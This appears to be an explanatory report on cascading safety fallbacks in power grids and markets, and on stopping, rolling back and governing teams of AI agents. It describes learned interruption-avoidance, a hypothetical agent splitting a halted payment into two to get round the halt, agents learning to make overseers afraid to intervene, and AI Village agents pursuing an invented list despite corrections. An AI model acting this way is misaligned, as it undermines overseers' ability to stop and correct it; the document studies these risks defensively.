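The margin between normal operation and disconnection was also very small. Spain let its grid operate at up to 435 kV, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some relays were set to trip below even those limits, and some tripped instantly, leaving no time for the voltage to fall again.

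The grid's emergency defence made no difference. As generators went offline, the frequency fell, and automatic systems disconnected customers to rebalance supply and demand. These systems worked as designed, but they were designed for a shortage of power. Customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting it can push the voltage even higher. The fallbacks conflict because the right response to low frequency can be the wrong one for high voltage.

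The first disconnection did not make a collapse inevitable. Albustami and Taha simulated a similar chain on a grid with 2,000 nodes. In 57 simulations of the grid's original state and variations on it, the cascade stopped after at most four plants had disconnected. They reproduced the blackout's mechanism by stressing the grid, with more renewable plants on a fixed ratio and fewer conventional generators running. $R$ therefore depends on the whole system's state as well as the protection settings, and can rise from one hour to the next even if nobody changes a relay.

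### Who was to blame?

The main dispute is over who should have controlled the voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, says that certain generators failed to provide the voltage control the rules required, and that its reactors could not make up for this. The large power companies blame Red Eléctrica. The president of their association says the operator ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (conventional plants whose spinning machines turn in step with the grid), despite earlier warnings about voltage (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026).

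The panel's findings give each side some support. Several conventional generators met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time, but the rules set no response time and the generators faced no penalty for missing the targets. The panel did not assign liability, so the courts may have to. According to Euronews' *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout* (2026), the oil company Repsol has sued Red Eléctrica and the distribution companies of three groups for €120 million over damage to five industrial sites.

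In the panel's simulations, even much more inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with Europe. Some commentators had blamed a lack of inertia for the blackout. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) also rejects the idea that there was simply too much renewable energy. Renewable plants can control voltage, but Spain had not required them to. Red Eléctrica had noticed this gap and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

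### The trading halts of 24 August 2015

US exchanges protect investors from sudden price swings by pausing trading in individual securities. Each share or exchange-traded fund (a fund that people can buy and sell like a share) has a permitted band around its recent average price. If its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for at least five minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved this system, called "limit up-limit down", in 2012, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. The system followed the flash crash of May 2010.

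On the morning of 24 August 2015, amid fears about China's economy, US share prices opened sharply lower and the system halted trading 1,278 times. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all of these halts to 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds. But Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports an estimate, cited by an SEC commissioner, that funds had more than 1,000 halts, or about 85% of the total. The figures are consistent if 1,278 is the total for shares and funds, since 85% of that is 1,086. More than 1,000 halts among 327 products is an average of at least three each.

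Halts in shares can lead to halts in funds. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying the fund and selling those shares when the fund is too cheap. Suppose a fund holds ten shares worth $10 each, and three stop trading. If each of those three could reopen anywhere between $7 and $10, the fund is worth between $91 and $100, and a cautious trader will offer no more than $91. That low offer may push the fund to the edge of its own price band. If the fund then stops trading too, people who use it to offset the risk of other investments may withdraw their offers for those as well. The SEC's chair said some funds traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings that morning.

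The opening procedure also caused halts. When a security had no trades in the opening auction, the system centred its first price band midway between the best offers to buy and sell. If a fund is worth $98 but the only offers are to buy at $60 and to sell at $100, the midpoint is $80, and a 10% band allows trades only between $72 and $88. The band therefore prevents trading at the fund's true value. According to the exchanges' later analysis, summarised by the SEC, most halts were in securities with no opening trade. A rule change in July 2016 replaced the midpoint with the previous day's closing price.

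The published counts do not separate halts caused by other halts from halts caused directly by the sell-off or a badly placed price band, so $R$ cannot be estimated from them. August 2015 is good evidence that pauses can interfere with pricing, but the Iberian blackout is stronger evidence of a chain in which each protective action triggers the next.

### Ways to stop a cascade

The simplest remedy is to *ride through* a brief disturbance, or wait to see whether it passes. In Albustami and Taha's simulations, plants disconnect after one second if the voltage is 10% too high, but after 0.16 seconds if it is 20% too high. The expert panel recommends checking the settings of existing relays and requiring small solar installations to ride through high voltage.

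The cost is that equipment has to endure high voltage for longer, and waiting helps only if something else brings the voltage down. In Spain, it stayed more than 10% too high for 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026). A delay of one second would have run out long before then, although the voltage might not have risen so far if the first plants had stayed connected. (Europe's system for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so Spain's never qualified.)

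Engineers can also stagger the thresholds so that fewer agents fall back at once. Suppose one plant has disconnected, four remain, and each disconnection raises the voltage for the rest by 2 kV:

| How far the four plants are below their thresholds | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 and 2 kV | All four disconnect together |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 kV | They disconnect one after another |
| 2, 6, 8 and 10 kV | One disconnects, and the cascade stops |

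Small steps between thresholds only slow the cascade, which may still give other controls time to act. To stop it, at least one step has to be larger than the rise each disconnection causes. The drawback is that the plant with the lowest threshold always disconnects first, while the one with the highest needs equipment that can withstand a larger rise.

Another approach is to reduce each fallback's effect on the others. The panel recommends that renewable plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage and that reactors switch on automatically. If each disconnection in the example raised the voltage by only 1 kV, the cascade would never start. Such measures cost money. A study in *Joule*, reported in SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo de apagones* (2026), estimates that spending an extra €1.1–2.5 billion a year, about 2% of what Europe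 now spends on its electricity system, could reduce the risk of blackouts during the move to clean energy.

Operators can also look for dangerous combinations in advance. Albustami and Taha's method calculates how much each possible disconnection would raise the voltage at every relay and compares that rise with the relay's remaining margin. If more plants would disconnect, it adds their effects and repeats the comparison. In tests on five simulated grids, it flagged every event that caused further disconnections within the short period it examined. But it requires the relays' settings, or at least their possible range, and investigators had trouble collecting such data even after the blackout.

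### Starting again

Restarting needs coordination too, because agents that return in the wrong order can trigger the protections again. After the blackout, operators in Spain tried to restart several regions separately, using power stations that can start without outside power. The attempts failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other places, which had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. Solar plants that operators could not control made the small restarted grids unstable. Operators did not fully restore Spain's transmission grid until about 4 am the next day.

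The panel wants clear rules for when solar plants may reconnect, and realistic restart tests every three years. In October 2026, Spain's competition regulator warned that the restoration process had never been fully tested (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). Full tests are hard to arrange, presumably because they would require deliberately blacking out a country.

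Exchanges had a similar problem in August 2015 because they had no uniform approach, according to Katten's *Research Note Equity Market Volatility*, a law firm's summary of the SEC staff's analysis. If a share reopens on one exchange while others still treat it as halted, traders cannot be sure the price they see is reliable. A year later the exchanges agreed to harmonise their halts, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016). Waiting for an orderly reopening gives traders a more reliable price, but investors must wait longer to sell.

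A still broader remedy is to stop everything at once. US exchanges pause all share trading if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, so no fund has to trade while the shares it holds are paused. This also halts securities that were trading normally, and it did not apply on 24 August because the index fell by less than 7%. Acting on a whole area can also go wrong if the overseer considers only one danger. When the Iberian operators calmed the oscillations across the whole grid, they also raised its voltage.

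### The case for local protection

A generator disconnects itself because high voltage can destroy its insulation and electronics. If it stays connected to help the grid and breaks down, it cannot help restart the grid. Its owner would pay for the repairs, while most of the benefit of staying connected would go to others.

The Investment Company Institute, which represents US investment funds, argues that price limits worked in August 2015 and that other trading rules were at fault. Without the limits, investors who had left orders to sell at any price could have sold for even less.

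These are good reasons to keep local protection, but not to keep every setting. Some Spanish plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, so correcting their relays would have exposed their equipment only to voltages it was already supposed to withstand. Repsol's claim also illustrates that a blackout can damage equipment whose owners had no say in how the generators protected their own. A robotaxi that stops in front of an ambulance likewise puts people other than its owner at risk.

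### When agents can see a cascade coming

A relay responds to the voltage it measures and does not anticipate what other relays will do, so engineers who know the settings can calculate which plant will disconnect next. Agents that plan, however, may react to a cascade they expect before it reaches them.

In the last row of the table above, the cascade stops after one more disconnection. If the operators of the other three plants expected everyone else to disconnect, they might disconnect immediately to be safe, and the grid would lose all four. Operators who could plan might instead prevent the cascade by agreeing to absorb more reactive power. The same physical margins could therefore lead to a higher or lower $R$, depending on what the agents expect of each other.

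August 2015 was partly a case of this, because the price limits followed fixed rules but the traders did not. They could hold back their offers because they were unsure when a share would reopen. An $R$ measured in the past may stop being accurate once agents learn from the last cascade, or find that they can profit by triggering other agents' fallbacks. Anyone giving AI agents circuit breakers would need to test the breakers on agents that know about them. The grid evidence still applies in one respect, which is that a cascade needs no planning or bad intent. Protections that each make sense alone can bring down a system if each one that acts makes the next more likely to act.

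## What goes wrong when one member of a team of AI agents is stopped?

Stopping a single agent can do damage if others depend on its work. Suppose a bakery company uses three AI agents to change its flour supplier. The canceller ends the contract with the old supplier, the buyer orders from a new one, and the payer sends the new supplier $50,000. After the first two finish, an overseer notices that the bank account on the invoice differs from the one on file, and halts the payer. Halting the payment is sensible because the invoice may be fraudulent, but it leaves the company with no supplier.

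The flour in stock gives the overseer some time. If the company has enough for ten days and the new supplier delivers seven days after payment, the payer can stay halted for three days without harm. After that, the stock will run out before the new flour arrives, even though no agent has done anything since the halt. A half-finished business task may become unsafe if it is left halted, whereas a robot that has braked to a stop is usually safe for as long as it stays there.

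The overseer has four basic responses:

| Response | Result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop only the payer | The order waits for payment | The other two agents carry on as if the payment had gone out |
| Stop all three agents | The agents change nothing further | Nobody is working on getting flour |
| Let the payment finish | Flour arrives, if the invoice is genuine | $50,000 goes to a fraudster |
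| Undo the earlier steps | The company cancels the order and asks the old supplier to resume | The old supplier refuses or charges more |

The best response depends on the reason for the halt. If the payer only needs a software update, letting the payment finish first delays the update by a few minutes. If the invoice looks fraudulent, a person can phone the supplier, check the account number and make the payment in the payer's place. If an attacker may have reached all three agents, it is safer to stop them all, as long as someone else can still arrange a delivery.

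Changing the order of the steps would avoid most of the problem:

| Order of steps | Halt after the first step | Halt after the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel, order, pay | No supplier | No supplier, and an unpaid order |
| Order, pay, cancel | The old supplier, and an unpaid order | Two suppliers |

If the company's agents sign the new flour contract before cancelling the old one, the overseer can halt any agent at any point and the company will still have flour, though it may have to pay for more than it needs for a while. Black-Box Simplex similarly keeps its old plan until a new one has passed the safety check. But if the old contract forbids buying from anyone else, the company has to cancel first and be ready to recover from a halt.

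### One agent's rollback can force others back

Computer scientists worked on this kind of recovery long before AI agents existed. A program can save its state at a *checkpoint* and return to that state after an error, which is called a rollback. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, recall the *domino effect*, a danger Randell described in 1975. If programs that exchange messages save and restore their states separately, a single error can leave all of them unable to recover.

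Suppose the three agents saved these checkpoints while planning the change of supplier:

| Agent | Last checkpoint | Message it sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Canceller | 9:00 | 9:08, to the payer: the old supplier's final bill |
| Buyer | 9:05 | 9:12, to the canceller: a new supplier is available |
| Payer | 9:10 | 9:20, to the buyer: the budget is $50,000 |

At 9:30, the payer finds that it misread the budget and returns to its 9:10 checkpoint. This cancels the 9:20 message in which it sent the budget to the buyer. The buyer has already used that figure, so it has to return to its 9:05 checkpoint. That cancels the buyer's 9:12 message to the canceller, which has to return to its 9:00 checkpoint. The canceller's 9:08 message to the payer is then cancelled too. The payer's 9:10 checkpoint includes that message, so the payer has to discard the checkpoint and start from the beginning.

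Velardi (1983) traces the same back-and-forth between two programs and names Randell's remedy, the *conversation*. Programs save their states as they enter a conversation, then exchange messages only with each other until all of them have passed a check. If one fails, they all return to their saved states. Fast agents therefore have to wait for slow ones, and a failure in a long conversation can undo more work.

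A conversation also rolls back only the programs in it. If the canceller emailed the old supplier at 9:15, returning those programs to their 9:00 state does not withdraw the email.

### Recording where the team had got to

Before restarting a halted team, the overseer needs to know how far it had got. Asking each agent in turn can give a false picture even if every answer is accurate. Suppose the buyer sends the payer an instruction to pay the invoice:

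- The payer reports before the instruction arrives, and the buyer reports after sending it. The combined record shows an order but no instruction waiting for the payer. A team that restarts from this record never pays.
- The buyer reports before sending the instruction, and the payer reports after receiving it. The record shows an instruction that nobody has sent. After a restart, the buyer sends it again, and the payer may pay twice.

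In 1985, Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, showed how to avoid both errors without stopping the work. They compare the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds, which takes several pictures because no single one can cover the scene. Their method uses *markers*, special messages that have no effect on the work itself:

1. An agent records its own state. It then sends a marker to every agent it can message, before sending them anything else.
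2. An agent that receives a marker and has not yet recorded its state does so before reading any further messages. It then sends out markers of its own.
3. If an agent has already recorded its state, it also saves any message that arrives ahead of the sender's marker. That message was in transit when the team's state was recorded.

In the first case above, the instruction reaches the payer after the payer has recorded its state but before the buyer's marker arrives. The payer saves the instruction as in transit, so a restarted team would still pay. In the second case, the buyer's marker reaches the payer before the instruction does, so the payer's record cannot include an instruction that is missing from the buyer's record.

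The method assumes that messages arrive in the order sent, that none get lost, and that all travel along known channels. Language-model agents are programs in which a model like those behind chatbots chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as email. The last assumption often fails for them because they may also affect one another through shared files, websites and outside companies. A bank, for example, does not pass on markers, so someone still has to ask it whether the $50,000 has left the account.

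### Sagas: a compensating action for every step

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, dealt with database tasks that take hours or days, such as booking several flights for a customer who pauses between choices. Locking every flight until the customer has finished would hold up everyone else. They proposed splitting such a task into steps $T_1, \dots, T_n$ that take effect one at a time, and giving each step a compensating action $C_i$. The system guarantees that it will either complete every step or carry out

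$$T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_1.$$

In other words, if the task stops after step $j$, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. For the change of supplier, the actions might be:

| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the old contract | Ask the old supplier to reinstate it | A higher price |
| Order from the new supplier | Cancel the order | A cancellation fee |
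| Pay | Ask for a refund | The whole loss, if the supplier is a fraudster |

If the overseer halts the payer before it pays, the system cancels the new order and then asks for the old contract back. The alternative is *forward recovery*, which completes the missing steps instead of compensating for earlier ones. This assumes that every step will succeed if the system retries it often enough, so it doesn't help when the problem is a fraudulent invoice.

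Compensation does not return everything to its earlier state. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations, a saga adds one, and two other customers then book seats, making 43. The system compensates by subtracting one, which leaves 42. Restoring the count to 40 would delete the other customers' bookings. Similarly, by the time the bakery asks for its contract back, the old supplier may have sold its flour to someone else. People use sagas despite this risk so that others don't have to wait.

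Some actions are hard to take back. Garcia-Molina and Salem note that it may be impossible to undo firing a missile. They suggest compensating for a letter by sending a second one that explains the problem, and for a cheque by telling the bank to stop payment. But the recipient may already have acted on the first letter by the time the second arrives.

Disclosing a secret is worse because the company can't fully undo it, so only a check beforehand gives full protection. If the buyer posts a password online, the company can change it, but anyone who used it in the meantime keeps whatever they copied. If the buyer sends a secret recipe to the wrong supplier, the company can demand its deletion or go to court, but it can't make the supplier forget the recipe.

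The compensating action can fail too. If it contains a bug, the saga can neither finish nor go back. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having a second version of the action ready, or asking a programmer to repair it. Waiting for the repair does little harm in their database, because an unfinished saga locks no part of it and so barely slows anyone else. The bakery can't wait as long, because it has only ten days of flour.

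When a saga's steps run in parallel, the system can respond to one failure by terminating all the saga's processes and then compensating for every completed step. This works because the component that manages sagas keeps running and has its own log. An overseer who stops a whole team of agents needs a similar component that stays running and has its own records and access. If only the canceller has the login for the old supplier's website, the company can't return to that supplier through the website once the canceller is stopped.

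### SagaLLM and ALAS

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of language-model agents. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a budget of $5,000. Separate agents book the flights, hotels and trains, and each booking has a matching cancellation. The system keeps a log outside the models that records what each agent did and why, how to reverse it, and which steps depend on which others. If a booking fails, the system uses these dependencies to choose what to cancel, then replans only the affected part of the trip. Other agents check for broken constraints, because models often miss their own mistakes.

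A March 2025 test of the system used four planning problems, two of which included a disruption. In one, a family has to be home for dinner at 6 pm, and the father's flight lands at 4 pm instead of 1 pm. The language model Claude 3.7, working alone, produced a new plan that left the oven unattended, allowed only 30 minutes for a one-hour drive and moved dinner to 6:30, although its instructions ruled out all three.

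In the other example, friends are driving to a wedding when an accident near the airport triples travel times. Another model, DeepSeek R1, planned as if a completed action had never happened. It told a driver to set out for the airport at 1:00, although under the original schedule that driver had already arrived by 12:40. SagaLLM's log is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. If a driver has covered 10 minutes of a 40-minute journey, only the remaining 30 minutes triple, so the whole journey takes 100 minutes.

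Chang and Geng compare individual plans but report no success rates. They say only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also print a workable plan from GPT-o1, which they criticise as less precise. The disruptions were delays, not orders to stop an agent, and the schedules were hypothetical, so no outside company could refuse a cancellation.

The evidence is somewhat better for a follow-up system, *ALAS* (Chang and Gerng, 2025), which pairs each working agent with another that handles its failures. When something goes wrong, the system first tries to retry, roll back or delay steps near the problem rather than replan everything. In an example with several factory machines, one machine breaks down for 3 time units. The whole job would have taken 19 units without the breakdown. It takes 26 if the machines only pass the delay along, and 22 if they also reorder their queues.

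In ten runs of the dinner problem, ALAS found a valid new plan every time, while DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 failed in 7 of 10 cases. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. The comparison models are also from early 2025, and later models would probably make fewer of these mistakes on their own.

ALAS has one coordinating model that tracks the team's progress and warns agents about disruptions. Chang and Geng mention backup coordinators only as a possible extension, so halting the coordinator would affect the team much more than halting any other agent. If a local repair is impossible or would take too many resources, ALAS ends the task to keep the disruption from spreading. In the bakery example, all three agents would be stopped and no flour would be on the way.

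### When a restart repeats the payment

Suppose the overseer halts the payer after it sends the payment request but before the bank replies. The company doesn't know whether the payment went through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two ways to continue. The agent can retry blindly, which creates a second payment if the first succeeded, or it can treat the outcome as unknown until the bank provides evidence.

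Ordinary software can often retry a payment safely because it sends the same reference number each time, so the bank can recognise the duplicate. A language model may write the request afresh, with a new reference number. *ACRFence* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes the transfer, then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a broken reply that crashes the agent, and the agent's software automatically restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent tries again with a new reference number, the bank treats the request as a new transfer, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

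Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint does not reverse a bank payment it has already made. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a security study of checkpoints and rollback, found five recurring kinds of failure and concluded that restoring a checkpoint correctly does not make recovery secure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* summarises what appears to be the same study. In five agent frameworks (toolkits for building agents), researchers demonstrated a double payment, unauthorised forwarding of emails and a way round a malware check.

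*ACRFence* collects problems that users reported in 12 agent frameworks and coding tools. In Cursor, a coding tool, undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents. The reports for OpenHands, another coding system, involve parallel agents and repeated commits (saved changes to a program). These reports are good evidence that one agent's recovery can disturb others, but not of how often it happens.

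One way to reduce the damage is to delay outside effects. In *Mnemosyne* (2026), an agent can only propose an action. The system checks the proposal against a list of rules and, if it passes, records it in a permanent log. Messages to the outside world leave only after that, through a holding area called an outbox. For the bakery, a rule could require the company to have at least one confirmed supplier at all times, so the system would reject the cancellation until the new order was confirmed. The system can enforce only the rules that someone has written down, and once a message has left the outbox, the company can only compensate for its effects.

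Rolling back a team also requires restoring each agent's memory and its surroundings together. If the overseer restores only the canceller's memory, the canceller will treat the old contract as still running. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both, which is possible when the surroundings are files and programs on a computer the company controls. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls rollback the most demanding of its six ways of interrupting an agent, because it needs saved checkpoints and a way to compensate for each outside effect, which may not exist.

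Developers therefore have many designs to choose from but few measurements of how well they work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that the literature often claims recoverability "but rarely demonstrates" it. It recommends measures that database engineers already use, such as the average time to recover and the share of recoveries that succeed. A good test for a team of agents would halt one agent at each possible step and count how often the task ends in an acceptable state. The bakery's three steps have only a handful of points to test, but developers would have to test a sample for a team that takes thousands of actions.

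### What an agent learns from being stopped

If agents learn from experience, a halt can also change how they behave on later tasks. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and comes to prefer the actions that earn more. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor jobs therefore earn 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only meant to keep it dry.

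An agent is *safely interruptible* if, however often people have stopped it, it eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever stop it again. It then has no reason to avoid or seek out the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong treat a stop order as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, not as an event in its environment. While the order is in force, the agent follows separate instructions, such as standing still.

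With this setup, some learning methods, such as *Q-learning*, are already safe. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available in it, while a similar method, *Sarsa*, uses the action the agent actually takes. Suppose that outdoors, carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0, and a person stops the robot half the time. Q-learning still values being outdoors at 1, so the stops make no difference, but Sarsa values it at 0.5 and learns to avoid going out. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by having it use the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

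The proof assumes that the agent ignores some stop orders, though fewer and fewer over time. The agent has to keep trying every action in every situation to learn its true value, and it can't do this if people always stop it in the same place. Under one permitted schedule, it ignores a fraction $1/\ln t$ of stop orders at step $t$, which is about 14% after 1,000 steps and 7% after a million. If three agents followed this schedule independently, then after a million steps all three would obey a joint stop order only about 80% of the time.

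Other schedules make the agents more obedient, but no schedule that meets the condition reaches 100% obedience in situations where the overseer would always stop them. Someone overseeing real payments would presumably insist on full obedience and accept that the agents might not learn everything.

### Learning from a teammate's interruptions

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) proved in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learning's protection can fail in a team. Suppose the bakery's buyer earns 10 when a new supplier delivers and 6 when it renews the old contract. The overseer halts the payer on half of all new orders. Nobody stops the buyer, but its new orders now earn 5 on average, so it learns to renew the old contract. Q-learning is unaffected by stops that change the learning agent's own action, but these stops change the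 payer's action, so to the buyer they look like suppliers failing to deliver.

El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate a more dangerous version with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam sits in the front car and Bob's car follows. Adam often brakes by hand, which slows both cars. Bob's car loses a little reward whenever it gets too close, but Adam is afraid to brake when it is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns that it earns more reward by tailgating, because both cars then travel faster. Adam's brakes still work, but using them has become dangerous, even when snow on the road gives him a reason to slow down.

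The bakery's agents could learn something similar. If the overseer hesitates to halt a payment when the company has no other supplier, the team earns more reward by cancelling the old contract early. Rewarding the agents for getting payments through is enough for them to learn this, even if none of them intends it. They would then prefer the order of steps that makes a halt most harmful.

Orseau and Armstrong's definition does not carry over directly to teams, because the best action for one agent depends on what the others are doing, and all of them keep changing. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require two things:

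1. The agents keep trying every combination of actions in every situation, even as the chance that they obey a stop order approaches 100%.
2. Given the situation, the action and what the agents have learned so far, the next update to what they have learned does not depend on how often interruptions happen.

Whether a team can meet the second requirement depends on what each agent learns about. *Joint action learners* observe everyone's actions and learn a separate value for each combination. The buyer would learn that ordering is worth 10 when the payer pays and 0 when the payer does nothing. Halts change how often the buyer sees each combination, but not the values. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such a team meets both requirements if the agents explore enough and use a learning rule, such as Q-learning, that does not itself depend on interruptions.

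But the number of combinations of actions grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent has ten possible actions, three agents have 1,000 combinations in every situation, and ten agents have ten billion. The buyer also still has to predict the payer's action before choosing its own, and El Mhamdi and colleagues note that such predictions can reintroduce the influence of interruptions.

*Independent learners* learn only about their own actions. This takes much less computation, but they fail the second requirement. The proof uses two agents, A and B, that each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if they match. Suppose B currently prefers 1 but picks at random 20% of the time. B then chooses 0 in 10% of rounds, so A earns a reward 10% of the time when it chooses 0. Now suppose interruptions force B to choose 1 in 90% of rounds. A's choice of 0 then earns a reward only 1% of the time,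 so what A learns about its own action depends on how often someone interrupts B.

### Discarding interrupted experience

The proposed remedy is to send every agent a signal after each step indicating whether anyone on the team was interrupted, so that the agents learn nothing from interrupted steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners with this signal meet both requirements. In the bakery, the buyer would ignore orders where the overseer halted the payer, and would again learn that a new supplier is worth 10.

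Discarding data can also cause errors, as Orseau and Armstrong had warned. Suppose 20 of every 100 new suppliers are frauds, and the overseer halts payment to 15 of them after spotting warning signs. If the buyer discards those 15 cases, only 5 of the remaining 85 are frauds, so it will estimate the fraud rate at about 6% instead of 20%. The proof rules this out by assuming that interruptions depend on the situation and the agents' actions, but not on the outcome. Random inspections would satisfy this assumption, but a good overseer would tend to violate it because it tries to predict bad outcomes, often from information the agents don't have.

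The proof also assumes that every agent sees the complete state of the system. If the payer stops on Monday, the signal covers only Monday's step. When the flour fails to arrive the following week, an agent that can see the unpaid invoice can connect the shortage to the stop, but one that sees only the empty warehouse may still blame the supplier.

The theorems cover agents that store what they have learned in tables, with a separate entry for each situation. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks, on which language models are built, for later work. Even if a network discards the interrupted steps, it can learn too much from the situations that interruptions put the agents in. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggested, but did not test, having agents learn more often from periods when no agent had been interrupted for a long time.

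Some recent systems for language-model agents deliberately keep a record of the interrupted attempt. *AgentRewind* stores a memory of failed attempts, and the system in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) returns an agent to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. This makes sense when the agent has made a mistake, such as relying on a file that doesn't exist, but it is riskier when an overseer stopped the agent. For example, an agent that reads that the overseer halted its $50,000 payment might decide to send two payments of $25,000 instead.

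Deleting the note would not solve the problem, because the payer needs to know that the supplier hasn't been paid. The title of one recent paper describes the difficulty: *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026). Developers could let the agents work from a full record of what has and hasn't happened, but leave the halted episodes out of the data used for further training. The agents could still draw their own conclusions during the current task, so the overseer would also have to check whether, after a halt, the team starts to split payments or cancel contracts earlier.

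## Who should decide when many AI agents must be held back together?

The bakery owned all three agents, so one overseer could halt any of them. Now suppose the flour supplier and the bank use agents too. The bakery can stop its own payer but not the supplier's sales agent, and nobody can stop all the agents at once.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort deployments by how much governance the agents have in common. Their framework, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, has three tiers:

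- Singular governance: one organisation runs every agent and can stop any of them.
- Federated governance: several organisations accept common rules, such as a marketplace's terms. Each can stop its own agents, and the marketplace can suspend a participant.
- Open environments: agents deal with strangers on the public internet, and nobody has authority over them all.

In mid-2026, the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents on purpose, although coding tools already ran several in parallel. Most proposals for restraining agents as a group are therefore designed for systems that are only starting to appear.

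### Which engineering assumptions carry over?

The guarantees for robots and aircraft rest on assumptions that software agents meet only in part. The cases in this table are invented:

| Assumption | Agents that trade | Agents that write code | Agents that negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics | No. How far a large sale moves the price depends on who else is selling | Partly. A test copy predicts what a change does to the program, but not what users then do | No. An offer of $90 may bring a deal, a counter-offer or a walkout |
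| Measurable safety margin | Partly. A firm that has lost $40,000 of a permitted $50,000 has $10,000 left, but the market's stability has no such figure | Rarely. A program that passes 98 of 100 tests may still delete customer records | Partly. The remaining budget is a number, but the risk of giving away a secret is not |
| Identifiable neighbours | No. Any agent that reads the same news may sell at the same moment | Usually, within one project. The change log lists who edited each file | Partly. The buyer has the seller's account name, but ten accounts may belong to one seller |
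| Neighbours that follow the same rules | Partly. An exchange can reject orders outside a price band, but cannot make anyone keep buying | Yes, inside one company that blocks unreviewed changes | No. A seller's agent can invent a rival bid |
| Safe resting state | Often not. An agent halted between buying shares and hedging them is exposed to every price move | Usually. A change that nobody has installed does no harm, but a half-converted database may | Yes before signing, no afterwards, when deliveries fall due |
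| Timely communication | Not with people. Thousands of trades can take place before a supervisor reads an alert | Usually. A change can wait an hour for a reviewer | Usually, but a new spending limit may arrive just after the agent signs |

Coding agents inside one company come closest to the robots' situation, and negotiating agents from different companies are the furthest from it.

The assumption that plans can be predicted accurately is the hardest to replace. Black-Box Simplex depends on simulating each plan accurately, but Reid and colleagues point out that a group of language-model agents can start from the same state twice and produce different results. One safe simulated run therefore does little to guarantee that the real run will be safe. The number of possible states also grows rapidly with each added agent.

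Neighbours can be hard to identify because agents can affect each other without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a suitable name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, spending more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A monitor that tracked only messages would have missed the link the file created between agents.

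The same problem arises in markets. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) models a market partly by how strongly agents respond to common signals and how much they depend on the same suppliers of models, data and computing. Two trading agents that have never interacted can still respond to the same signals and depend on the same suppliers.

An agent that can identify its neighbours may still be wrong to trust them. Reid and colleagues cite a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf in which the agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the two sides are roughly balanced when competent humans play. The equal split in Distributed Simplex would be a poor rule for such a group, since an agent could promise its half and not deliver it.

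### Changing the environment to fit the assumptions

Nobody can shorten a robot's braking distance by rewriting physics, but people do write the rules of marketplaces and payment systems. Several controls that Reid and colleagues list would make the missing assumptions closer to true:

- A quota on a shared resource gives everyone a measurable margin.
- A register that ties each agent to a responsible person or company makes neighbours identifiable.
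- A compulsory message format makes agents send the same kinds of information.
- A cooling-off period before a deal takes effect creates a safer place to stop.
- A compulsory delay between a decision and the resulting trade leaves time for a warning to arrive.

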